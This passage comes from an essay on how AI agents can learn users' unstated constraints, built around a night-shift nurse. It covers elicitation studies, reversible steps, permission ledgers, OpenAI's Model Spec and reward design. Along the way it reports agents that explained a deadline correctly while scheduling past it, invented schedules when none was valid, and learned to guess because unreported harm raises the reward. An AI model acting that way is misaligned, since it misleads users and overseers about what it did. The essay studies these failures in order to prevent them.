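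Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a problem for any method that ends with the user approving a summary. The profiles could be accurate about everything they covered, and the agents still filled the gaps with a general willingness to help. An agent should keep a list of subjects it has never raised with the user, and it should not treat the user's satisfaction as an answer on any of them.

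### When users need to learn something first

The nurse may not know whether he could sleep at 26 °C, because he has never checked the temperature in bed. Asking him again would not help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often form their preferences during a conversation, and that different preferences need different kinds of help. A shopper can usually state a budget when asked, but may need to see a few sweaters before choosing a neckline and to have two fabrics explained before preferring one.

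In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten without help. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any answer that wasn't blank, so these figures don't show that the preferences were well founded. Participants also needed help with different features, so an agent cannot use one fixed script for everybody.

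Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark, CoShop, on the same idea. An agent talks with a simulated user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The user then picks one, and the pair succeed if it is the item that best matches the user's full preferences. The simulated user can consider a feature only after the agent has raised it helpfully, through a question, an example or an explanation.

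Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. When it had to learn them in conversation, it and the user succeeded 27.6 percent of the time. In these conversations, none of the five models passed 56 percent in any of the three catalogues. The models asked plenty of questions, but a fifth of GPT-5.2's only confirmed what the user had already said, and no model explained a technical feature without being asked. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's incomplete descriptions of items with complete ones raised its success rate from 36 to 46 percent.

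The low scores are partly a result of the study's design. The simulated users cannot learn about fabrics anywhere else, and the program that identified the feature each question referred to was right only 74 percent of the time. Still, the models could have explained things but did not.

The nurse doesn't know what a plan would feel like. An agent could tell him that the bedroom would be as warm at three o'clock as it was last Sunday evening, which he can judge. It could also offer two examples, such as 24 °C until five or 26 °C all day, and ask which would work. It needs to include "neither" as an option, because if both plans are impossible and he has to pick one, his choice will look like a preference.

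### Limits that users set themselves

Users can state a limit directly as a deadline, a temperature range or a minimum bank balance, much as they could with the slider for the Ontario thermostats. The agent can then apply the number without interpreting it. But as *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026) points out, residents do not naturally describe what they want in schedules, setpoints and numerical weights.

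The form of the setting also matters. *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimization* (Fanitabasi and Pournaras, 2019) describes a phone app in which people entered three numbers for each appliance: a preferred start time s, a duration d, and a flexibility f in minutes. The software could then start the appliance at any time from s − f to s + f. The app asked people directly because estimates from past consumption miss unusual days, such as days when a household has guests or is on holiday.

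Suppose a child comes home with muddy kit at four, and the wash has to start by nine for the kit to dry overnight. The parent would like to start at four, but entering four with 150 minutes of flexibility would allow the machine to run at half past one, before the child is home. Entering half past six with 150 minutes covers the right period but wrongly records half past six as the preferred time. An earliest start and a latest finish would be easier to enter and would describe the limit correctly.

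Language models let people state such limits in ordinary sentences, but the agent still has to obey them. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that scheduled a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger using half-hourly British electricity prices. Over one week, the three commercial models achieved at least 96.7 percent of the savings that perfect scheduling would have made compared with a simple midnight timer. In 13 harder scenarios, where low cost conflicted with constraints such as deadlines and power limits, compliance ranged from 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 50 percent for Llama-3.3 70B.

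In one scenario with a 6:30 a.m. deadline and no time to spare, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash explained the deadline correctly but scheduled a start half an hour too late. A user who read the explanation would have thought the schedule was right. Jonah and colleagues recommend that a separate program check every schedule against the limits before any device starts. This check requires few resources and does not depend on how good the model is.

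### Stating limits and showing them through choices

An agent could learn from people's past choices instead of asking them questions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 Americans. Each person made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Later they made 13 new choices, and versions of Claude Opus 4.5 given different information tried to predict them.

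| What the agent had | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs. Easy pairs, in which one lottery was clearly better, told the agent less because nearly everybody chose the same way. The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so text could carry the information and people had simply left much of it out. (Their own instructions averaged 239 characters, and the AI's averaged 1,546.)

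Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices worked better for 46 percent of people, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the rest did equally well with either. When asked which of the two an agent should use, people picked the one that worked better for them only slightly more often than chance. An agent therefore shouldn't rely on users to know which method suits them.

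The three-point advantage of choices is weak evidence about constraints, because everyone in the experiment could choose any lottery and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. The nurse's records may come from years when he worked days, and they don't show a limit that has never affected a choice. A sentence such as "I have $600 of bills next week" gives the agent information that past choices don't contain. The AI-written instructions would not have helped here either, since the AI had only past choices to work from.

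Records are most useful when they contain the constraint itself. The agent in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) infers when a car must be charged from events in its owner's calendar, without being told. It cannot do this for a night shift that appears only on the hospital's roster. An agent also may not use a history well even when it has one. When Saracay and colleagues gave two models their users' past ratings, both scored lower in all three catalogues.

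Records and statements will sometimes conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave agents both, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent. Agents have good reason to favour the statement when it describes a constraint, because constraints can change. If the nurse says he can't have a hot bedroom, a record of warm afternoons over ten earlier summers shows only that he could have one in the past.

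### Asking for the limit without the reason

To plan the nurse's cooling, the agent needs to know "not above 24 °C before 5 p.m. on workdays", but not whether he works nights, has migraines or looks after a baby. Asking only for the limit lets people keep the reason private. It should also produce more honest answers, because people who don't want to explain themselves have less reason to say "no problem" when there is one.

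Some people want to give the reason for a constraint. Participants in Fell's study chose to include health conditions, political affiliations and a history of homelessness in their agents' profiles, even after a reminder that such information is sensitive. But they were talking to a university researcher, and several said they would trust an agent from an energy supplier less. In Bristol, most people thought they had little control over their data anyway, but one said having to share it would put them off taking part.

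An agent that knows the nurse sleeps until five can also keep the washing machine quiet, hold back phone calls and avoid afternoon deliveries. If he gives only his temperature limit and not the reason, the agent has to ask about each of these. A reasonable compromise is to ask where else the limit applies: "Should I avoid noise and calls in those hours too?" He can answer yes without mentioning his job. The agent should not pass on even the limit itself to the utility or the dentist without permission, because a person who must never be disturbed before five probably works nights.

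### Follow-up and expiry

An answer such as "not before five" leaves out how firm the limit is and how long it will last. The agent can find out both by asking, "Is that every workday, and should I check again in a few months?" The people in Bristol wanted settings that varied by day of the week and by season. They also wanted to make single exceptions without changing the regular schedule, so an agent should not treat one exception as a new rule.

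The agent should check more often on the kinds of limits that lapse quickly. Suppose it has stopped warming the nurse's house in the afternoon, which costs him $40 a month in lost savings if he has since moved to day shifts. If 5 percent of limits like his lapse each month, a check after one month is worth 0.05 × $40 = $2, which is more than the 50 cents at which he values the attention it takes. If only 1 percent lapse, the same check is worth 40 cents, so the agent should wait another month. A limit caused by a fever lapses sooner, so the agent should check on it within days.

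When the time comes, the agent should keep to the old limit until he replies. If the limit still holds, dropping it would make him lose a day's sleep, which is much worse than another day without the savings.

An agent also has reason to ask when new information conflicts with old. In one scenario, Jonah and colleagues gave an agent a user instruction that clashed with a deadline in the calendar, and scored the agent as correct if it kept to the calendar. In a real home, the instruction might mean the calendar is out of date.

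### Several people in one home

The person who sets up the app often isn't the one who does the washing. Bird and Chitchyan found that one parent managed most of the washing in families with small children, while in shared houses several people used the same machine. Fell's agents each represented one person, and he warns that an agent acting for a household may need to hear from everyone in it.

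An agent that asks several people about their constraints can average their preferences, but its plan has to satisfy every person's firm limits. In EnergyBridge, household members can state conditions for a revised plan, but the simulation then averages their chances of accepting it. If three housemates each have a 90 percent chance of accepting and the fourth, who sleeps in the day, has none, the average is 67.5 percent, and the plan goes ahead about two times in three. If no plan satisfies everyone's limits, the agent has to tell the household. In Jonah and colleagues' tests, two of the five models sometimes invented a schedule when no valid one existed.

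Leaving out reasons helps here too, because a housemate who opens the app sees "quiet until five" and not a diagnosis.

### The burden on people with many limits

Someone with a free afternoon can answer one question and be done. A parent with a night job, a shared washing machine and a sick child may have ten limits, each with its own follow-up question and expiry date, and less time to explain them. If a discount depends on flexibility, that parent also gets a smaller discount despite answering more questions.

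An agent can reduce the work of answering by applying one answer to every device and letting people reuse yesterday's settings, as Fanitabasi and Pournaras's app does. It should also accept a broad refusal, such as "leave weekdays alone", and stop asking. Answering in more detail may still be worthwhile for people who want to do it. In the EnergyBridge role-play, people playing a caregiver accepted 80.2 percent of the tailored plans and 42.9 percent of the rival agent's, the largest difference for any of the six characters.

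### Three questions for the nurse

For the thermostat, the agent could write: "I could save you about $40 a month by letting the house warm to 28 °C between noon and six on workdays. Does anyone need it cooler during those hours? A time and a temperature are enough." This is better than asking "Any constraints on your cooling?" because the nurse can see that the plan would heat his bedroom while he sleeps. "Anyone" also covers people he lives with, and the last sentence makes clear that he doesn't have to explain why.

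An agent booking a dentist appointment can ask the user, "They have Tuesday at 1 p.m. or Thursday at 5:30 p.m. Could you make either, or neither?" If the agent asked "When are you free?", he might reply "most afternoons", meaning only that he isn't at work then. Offering two quite different hours makes him picture each one. If he accepts only the later slot, the agent can ask whether to avoid early afternoons in future.

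Before moving money into savings, the agent could ask the user, "I'm about to move $400 of your $900 into savings. Is anything due in the next two weeks that you don't pay every month, such as a yearly fee or a repair? If so, how much should I leave in the account?" If it asked only "Can you afford to save $400?", he would look at his balance and say yes. Mentioning irregular bills gives him a reason to remember the registration fee and the garage, much as a similar prompt helped the credit union members. He can answer "$600" without explaining why.

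## How to act while a constraint is still unknown

The nurse may never answer the question about his cooling, or he may reply "fine" on his way to work without reading it closely. The agent still has to run his house, calendar and bank account. It will sometimes guess wrong, but it has a good deal of control over how much a wrong guess harms him.

### Rules that make mistakes cheaper

A mistake does harm until somebody stops it, and some of that harm may be impossible to undo. The agent should therefore prefer steps it can reverse. For example, it should prefer an instant-access savings account to a one-year deposit, because the money can be returned the same day. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, favours steps the assistant can reverse itself over steps the user has to reverse. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails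 deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. The agent also has to reverse a step in time. Moving money to savings does no harm if it comes back before the nurse's registration fee is due, but if it comes back a day late, he has already paid an overdraft fee.

Small steps help because they can stay within a limit the agent doesn't know. The nurse has $900 but owes $600 in forgotten bills, which he can still pay after a transfer of $50 but not after one of $400. Short trials work in a similar way. If the agent lets his house warm up every working day for a month without checking, the plan is worth 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $600 = −$24 on the earlier figures. If it tries one afternoon and stops when a constrained user objects, the plan is worth 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $30 = $33. But the second figure holds only if every constrained user objects after the first day. If only half do, the value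 falls to $4.50, and below about 42 percent the trial is worse than doing nothing. The agent also learns little about a larger step from a successful small one, since someone who sleeps well at 24 °C may not sleep at all at 28 °C.

Proposing a plan before carrying it out is even less risky, because a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to read. The agent also has to decide what to do if nobody replies. "I'll start at noon unless you object" is a reasonable message about running the dishwasher, but if it is about the bedroom temperature of a man who is asleep at noon, he probably won't see it in time to object. When a mistake would cause harm, the agent should change nothing until it gets a reply.

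The proposal should state the assumption it depends on, such as "This assumes nobody sleeps at home between noon and six." The nurse can check that in a second, but judging a cooling schedule would take him some effort. In another of OpenAI's examples, an assistant about to book a business trip first lists what it plans to do and states its assumption that the traveller prefers non-stop flights. Users would not read a list of twenty assumptions, so the agent should include only those that would change the plan if false.

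An override reduces the harm from a mistake only if the person notices in time and can reach a working control. The customers in Colorado noticed, but the utility had locked their thermostats. The nurse can't use his working thermostat because he is asleep. The best override for him is one he sets beforehand, such as an instruction to restore the cooling whenever a bedroom sensor reaches 24 °C. An expiry time can also protect people who never get round to objecting. OpenAI required every agreed scope of work to include a time after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one.

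If the nurse declines a plan, the agent should drop it and avoid similar ones for now. Demanding a reason forces him to choose between explaining himself and making up an excuse. Repeating the request is worse, because people give in. Suppose each repetition has a 10 percent chance of wearing down someone who really can't manage the plan. After ten repetitions, about 65 percent of such people will have agreed, and the agent will have wrongly learned that they can manage it. The agent should raise the matter again only if something has changed, such as the plan itself, or if a review date he agreed to has arrived.

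### Willingness and permission

An agent that has watched the nurse for a year may be 95 percent sure that he would agree to something. The framework for proactive service that Tang and colleagues published in September 2026 separates such an estimate from permission. The estimate is part of the agent's model of the user and changes with everything he does. A ledger of permissions records what the agent may act on, for what purpose, by which actions and until when. The ledger changes only when a verified event shows that the user has consented, altered the scope or withdrawn consent. Accepting a suggestion last week does not count as such an event.

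At each moment the agent can stay silent, ask, assist (by offering information or a draft, say) or act. An action a is allowed only if the ledger permits it and

Pr[L(a) > H] ≤ ε,

where L(a) is the loss the action might cause, H is the level at which a loss becomes unacceptable, and ε is the highest tolerable chance of exceeding it. The agent then picks the most valuable of the allowed actions.

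Tang and colleagues use firm conditions because a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty. Suppose electricity becomes so expensive that warming the nurse's house would save $10 a day instead of $2. The expected value of warming it without asking is then 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $30 = $6, so an agent that only maximizes expected value would go ahead. With H at $20 and ε at 5 percent, the conditions do not allow this, because there is a 10 percent chance of a $30 loss, but the agent may still ask him.

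The risk condition, like every rule based on the agent's own estimates, can fail when the agent overlooks a risk. An agent that has never thought of night work may put the chance of harm at 1 percent and let the plan pass. The permission condition doesn't depend on the agent thinking of every risk, and this seems to me the best reason for having it. A user can also read a ledger and cancel an entry, which he can't do with the agent's estimate of his willingness.

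Requiring explicit permission for every small thing would make an agent useless, so Tang and colleagues divide permission into levels. For a dentist's appointment, they might look like this:

| Level of permission | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Reading | Look at the calendar |
| Drafting | Write a request for Thursday at 5:30 p.m. |
| Reversible changes | Put a provisional entry in the calendar |
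| Contacting others | Send the request to the dentist |
| Irreversible commitments | Pay a deposit that the dentist won't refund |

When the agent is unsure, it can do less on its own, for example by drafting a request for a nurse to send. Whatever level of autonomy a user permits, the agent can't infer from that permission what the user is able to do. For example, a user may happily let the agent control his thermostat but be unable to sleep in the heat.

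### What people need to know before they agree

The nurse knows when he sleeps, and the agent knows that his bedroom will reach 28 °C at three in the afternoon, so neither can see the conflict alone. The nurse would give up some privacy by telling the agent about his sleep. If the agent tells him the temperature instead, he can make the comparison himself and say no without revealing when he sleeps.

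Agents often fail to tell users what an action will do before the users agree to it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* describes a simulated customer who wants to return several items and cancel a garden hose from an order that has not shipped yet. The shop's system can cancel only the whole order. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another version, which had to write private notes before each step, asked only for the reason for cancelling. The customer gave one and confirmed, without knowing that this would cancel the whole order.

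The researchers sorted what agents should disclose into five kinds: corrections of the user's false beliefs, available options, rules and limits, consequences, and useful facts the agent has looked up. Failed conversations most often lacked corrections and rules and limits, compared with successful conversations about the same tasks.

To test whether the omissions mattered, the researchers took 214 failed conversations and rewrote the agent's last message before its first change to an order or booking. Adding the missing information corrected that change in 11.7 percent of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 6.1 percent when they only made the message longer and 6.5 percent with the agent's private notes. This advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the conversation, when 20.3 percent of the failures had become successes with the missing information and 19.0 percent with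 the longer message. Giving the user the missing information improved the agent's next action, but other errors often made the conversation fail anyway.

Adding a few sentences that told agents to disclose such information before asking for a decision raised the success rate of the note-writing agents from 52.3 to 57.6 percent with GPT-4o and from 59.2 to 62.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3.1. The gains were smaller for agents that did not write notes. These are old models talking to a simulated customer, and the scores measure task completion, not whether anyone regretted the outcome.

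Telling the user about a constraint is different from telling other people. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from OpenAI's latest guidance. A user who confided a pregnancy to ChatGPT in one conversation later wants help writing to colleagues about changing the restaurant. ChatGPT should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy. The agent can plan around a constraint without giving the reason for it in the email.

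### What OpenAI asks of its models

Several AI developers now publish documents of this kind. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them. OpenAI's document is detailed enough to compare with the rules above.

The 2025 version told the assistant to look beyond the literal wording of a request to the intent behind it, using background knowledge and the user's history where available. The assistant could suggest what to say to a colleague the user was having trouble with, but it was never allowed to message the colleague on its own initiative.

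OpenAI asked that, when a request is unclear, the assistant give a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It wanted agents that can act in the world to lean towards caution and limit irreversible harm. But it also wanted the assistant to avoid trivial questions and generally assume that users have goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being".

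That assumption serves most people well, but it fails the nurse because the average person sleeps at night. The instruction to be cautious applies when the user's goals or values are unclear, and he clearly wants a lower bill and some sleep. An agent could therefore follow both instructions carefully and still heat his bedroom.

The guidance on autonomy and on unfinished tasks fits unseen constraints better. The assistant may politely object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It must also stay within the agreed scope, even when going further seems helpful. If it can't finish the task within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. In the nurse's case, an agent allowed to move $100 that finds a better interest rate for $400 must ask before moving the larger amount.

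OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the principles on scope and side effects to September 2025, when the company was releasing products that act on a user's behalf. An update in August 2026 added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and a larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

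OpenAI based its revised Model Spec on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part called "consider context carefully" covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. This part is more relevant to unseen constraints than anything about average users, although people's intentions and preferences are not the same as their constraints.

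Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", so much of the earlier guidance probably survives in some form. His main new criticism is that several principles already settle many of the added examples, so those examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The restaurant email may be one of these, since hardly anyone would defend revealing the pregnancy. In a harder example, a user would ask for something that an old memory suggests they can't do. The agent would have to weigh a possible limit against a clear instruction, without lecturing the user about their own life.

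### The case against caution

All these precautions deprive some users of benefits. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 households have a constraint that rules out a warm afternoon. Over a month, an agent that leaves all 1,000 thermostats alone spares those ten a loss of $600 each, or $6,000 in total, but the other 990 miss out on savings of $40 each, or $39,600 in total. Each loss is much larger than each saving, which is a reason to give the losses extra weight, but at some point the agent is depriving many people of money to avoid a rare mistake. Most of the Ontario households in the study by Blonz and colleagues barely noticed the changes to their cooling.

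OpenAI warned that requiring several confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests this week will probably approve the next one even if it could cause harm. Agents should therefore ask for confirmation sparingly, so that users consider each request carefully.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe, because the current state may be one the person can't tolerate. If an agent controls the heating for an elderly man and his living room has fallen to 12 °C, staying silent for fear of overstepping could do him serious harm. If the agent has already let the nurse's house warm up, making no change leaves it hot.

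The objection I find most persuasive is that it's condescending for an agent to decide which sacrifices are acceptable, since only the person affected can judge that. Once the agent knows that the nurse sleeps in the afternoon, it might stop showing him one o'clock appointments without telling him. He would usually welcome that, but it would also hide the specialist's only free slot, for which he would gladly set an alarm. The agent should show him the slot, mention that it falls in his usual sleeping hours, and let him decide. This adds only one line to the message.

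### Guessing from age, disability or income

An agent that knows nothing about a person's limits may still know their age. Older people are on average more sensitive to heat. In the American pricing trial by White and Sintov, time-of-use prices raised bills more for households with elderly or disabled members. An agent that ignores such differences could leave people in danger when a simple rule would have protected them.

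Group averages identify individuals poorly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households have older residents, and 30 percent of those households and 10 percent of the others can't tolerate a warm afternoon. The risk is three times as high for households with older residents, but 80 of the 140 households that can't tolerate the warmth have no older residents.

| | Cannot tolerate it | Can tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
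| Older households | 60 | 140 |
| Other households | 80 | 720 |

A rule that exempts every older household protects 60 of the 140 that need it. It misses the other 80, including the nurse, and takes the savings away from 140 older households that would have been fine. The agent may never discover these mistakes because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a system that stays silent can't observe whether the person wanted its help.

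Guesses about disability or income can also reveal something the person chose not to share, and they can be used to help or harm that person. A guess that someone is short of money could lead a savings app to move less money into savings, or a lender to offer an expensive loan.

I would let an agent use a guess about a user's constraints to decide which protections to offer or how carefully to check, but not to withhold an offer or charge more. The agent also shouldn't tell the user the guess. For example, it can ask "Does anyone need it cooler in the afternoon?" instead of "Since you are over 75, does the heat bother you?"

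### Safeguards for everyone and safeguards for some

The same table supports asking everybody. If the attention each household spends on a question is valued at 50 cents, asking the 200 older households costs $100 and can find at most 60 that need protection. Asking all 1,000 costs $500 and can find 140. The extra $400 can find 80 more households, each of which would otherwise lose $600 a month.

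Users also don't have to apply, produce a doctor's letter or accept a label to get universal safeguards such as an override, a minimum bank balance or a temperature limit. These safeguards also cover constraints that no administrator thought to list, such as night work.

But a protection designed for everyone may be too weak for the people at greatest risk. A cap of 27 °C for all would reduce the savings of people who don't mind 29 °C, and 27 °C might still be too hot for someone whose illness makes heat dangerous. Overrides and settings also require the user to do something, which a very ill person may not manage. Targeted help, such as a telephone call before a heatwave or an exemption that applies without any action on the day, can give each person much more protection because the utility provides it to fewer people. Like California's medical allowance, though, it reaches only those who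 know about it and qualify.

A basic set of controls for everyone works best alongside stronger protection for anyone who asks for it. Requiring proof makes sense when the protection is scarce or expensive. But if the utility protects a household by leaving its thermostat alone during an event, and the household loses the payment for that event, a flexible household gains little by pretending to need protection, so the utility can accept requests without proof.

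### When someone else needs the electricity

So far, only the user's own savings have been at stake. In a grid emergency, the nurse's need for cooling competes with the needs of strangers, some of whom may depend on electricity for medical equipment, so his constraint doesn't automatically take priority. He would also lose his cooling if the grid failed.

A utility can often exempt households that may be unable to cut back and still achieve the total reduction it needs. If all participating households would have made equal cuts and the utility exempts a tenth of them, the rest each have to cut about 11 percent more. That is a modest burden when most of them can easily bear it. The burden becomes large only when many households need exemptions, and a utility that has asked about constraints before the summer will know before an emergency how many do.

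The nurse's own agent should pass on the request and tell him how warm the bedroom will get, for how long, and what the grid operator expects to happen if too few people respond. It should not agree to sacrifice his sleep just because it has calculated that society would benefit, nor should it invent an illness to keep his cooling on. Similarly, if the hospital is short of staff, the agent can tell him that the ward needs someone on Sunday, but it should not accept the shift for him just because his calendar is empty.

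If the operator legally cuts the power, the agent can't prevent it and shouldn't try to get around it. The agent can still warn the user early, cool the bedroom beforehand if the grid has power to spare, and contact anyone he has named for outages.

Prior consent partly settles whether a utility may adjust a customer's thermostat without negotiating each time. Someone who joined the programme and took the payment agreed to this, and has little cause to complain about an inconvenience that the terms described. The utility also needs to be able to rely on the agreement, which is less useful to a grid operator if everyone can withdraw at the critical moment.

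But consent covers only what the person understood when giving it. It doesn't show that they are well enough today, and it doesn't bind a housemate who never signed. It also doesn't cover later changes to the terms, such as the loss of the override in Colorado. The utility can let people withdraw and still get the response it needs by enrolling extra homes. If it needs 1,000 homes to respond and expects 20 percent to withdraw, it can enrol 1,250. It should base that percentage on the hottest days on record, when more people will withdraw at once. The utility can withhold that day's payment from those who withdraw, but it shouldn't require them to give a reason.

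## Training agents to find constraints

A developer can write rules like these into an agent's instructions, but instructions only partly change a model's habits. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) prompted a small model to ask follow-up questions. The model asked more questions, but sometimes it did so when nothing was unclear, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training can change the habit itself if the reward, the score a model learns to raise, is higher for finding out than for guessing, but the usual rewards often don't meet that condition.

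### Why ordinary rewards favour guessing

Many assistants learn from raters who pick the better of two replies without seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer a complete answer built on an assumption over a question that doesn't provide an answer yet.

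An example from CollabLLM shows the same bias in an automatic judge. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply asked about such choices first. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the reply preferred the code. The question scored much higher once the reward included simulated later turns, in which the user's answer led to working code.

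Rewards for finishing the task have a similar fault, since agents can finish a task while breaking constraints, as they did in AM-Bench. These rewards can also differ from users' judgments of whether the task was finished. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They judged 33 percent of the conversations that earned the full reward to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6 percent of those that earned nothing to be successes.

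Guessing looks even better when users don't report harm. Suppose a company gives its agent 1 point for every task that draws no complaint and subtracts 0.05 for asking a question. One user in ten has a constraint that makes the usual plan harmful, and 30 percent of those users complain. Guessing scores 0.97 on average and asking scores 0.95, so training teaches the agent to guess. If every harmed user complained, guessing would score 0.90, less than asking.

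### Judging a question by what follows

*STaR-GATE* (2024) taught a model to ask questions by training it on those that had improved the later answer. Zhang and colleagues instead changed how raters compare replies. Each simulated user answers the model's question and sees the final answer before a preference is recorded. A reply's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted.

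If three of four people asking about "football" mean the American game, a direct answer about that game scores 75 percent, while a good clarifying question can score 100 percent. If all four mean the same game, the replies tie, and the method favours the direct answer to discourage needless questions. Models trained on these preferences matched the expected answers 4 to 5 percent better than models trained on standard preferences. But the score depends only on how many people get the right answer, so a wrong football result counts as much as an answer that makes someone lose a day's sleep.

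CollabLLM extended the idea to longer conversations in 2025. For each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average over several such continuations of

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + the judge's score for engagement,

where λ sets the penalty for text the user has to read and write. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

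The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 percent before training, but it also failed to answer directly in 28 percent of clear cases, up from 10 percent. The reward may partly explain this, because the length penalty stops growing at 1, after which further questions add no penalty, and the judge's score rewards engagement for its own sake.

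### Practice with simulated users

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides eight practice environments for this kind of training. In one, the agent plans a trip around preferences it has to draw out of a simulated user. In another, it guesses what the user is thinking of.

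Rewarding each turn separately made training collapse. A question that rules out half the possibilities in the guessing game earns nothing by itself, although the correct guess depends on it. The best version gave every turn in a conversation equal credit and scored the conversation as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rⱼ is the reward at turn j and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early progress count for more. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 0.565 across the environments. It averaged 0.508 when the rewards were simply added up, and GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.445.

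The discount suits a guessing game, but not a task in which the agent could overdraw a user's account. With γ at 0.9, a loss at turn 21 counts for only 12 percent of its size, and a fee charged the day after the conversation ends doesn't count at all.

The simulated users in UserRL were also mostly cooperative. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for training agents, describes later work that automatically rewrites precise requests as vague ones. The agent trained on the vague requests learned to ask questions only when it needed to. A developer could remove constraints from requests in the same way.

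### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

A more direct approach is to measure how much the answer tells the agent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to work alongside a customer-service agent. After each action in the company's system, the clarifier either asks the customer something or stays silent. Its reward is

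R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

Here G is a written statement of the customer's true goal, L is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, and A is the answer. P is the probability that the clarifier itself assigns to the statement, so the reward is positive when the exchange has made the true goal easier to predict, and it is zero when the clarifier asks nothing.

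One customer wanted to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. When the agent asked whether the customer still wanted the grey pair, the customer just said yes, and the average log-probability of the goal fell from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. When the agent instead asked how the customer would like to pay, the customer mentioned the gift card, and the average rose from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65.

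Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent and added 0.3 steps per task. With one of those agents, it asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 for the untrained clarifier. Deng and colleagues also trained a version using a language model's ratings of each question's quality as the reward. With the same agent, this version did as well on the shop tasks as the one trained with the information reward, but it succeeded on 8 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 17.3 percent.

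Like entropy, this reward ignores how much an answer matters to the user, so a hard-to-predict gift-card number can earn a higher reward than a medical limit. The clarifier also responds only after the agent has acted, which can be too late. In one test, a customer set a budget of up to $600 without making clear whether it covered the upgrade alone or the whole ticket. The clarifier asked which one the customer meant, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

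### An episode with a hidden constraint

Training for unseen constraints needs a reward based on what happens to the user. One practice episode could run like this:

1. Draw a user. One in ten works nights. The other nine are matched to them, with the same kind of home, meter readings, calendar and way of writing, but they sleep at night. For each night worker, also draw a reason for not mentioning it: nobody asked, it seemed obvious, it is private, or it slipped their mind.
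2. Send the agent an ordinary request, such as "Cut my electricity bill this month."
3. Let the agent ask, search the user's records, act or leave things alone. A few users have a current work roster in their email, a few have an outdated one, and most have none.
4. Have the simulated user answer in keeping with the reason drawn in the first step. Someone who wants privacy might give a temperature limit but not the cause.
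5. Run the simulated home for a month after the conversation and record how the user fared, including any harm they never reported.
6. Calculate the reward.

The reward can be

R = U − 0.50q − 0.10s,

where U is what the outcome was worth to the user in dollars, q is the number of questions and s the number of searches. The prices are the ones used earlier for the nurse's attention and for a search of his email.

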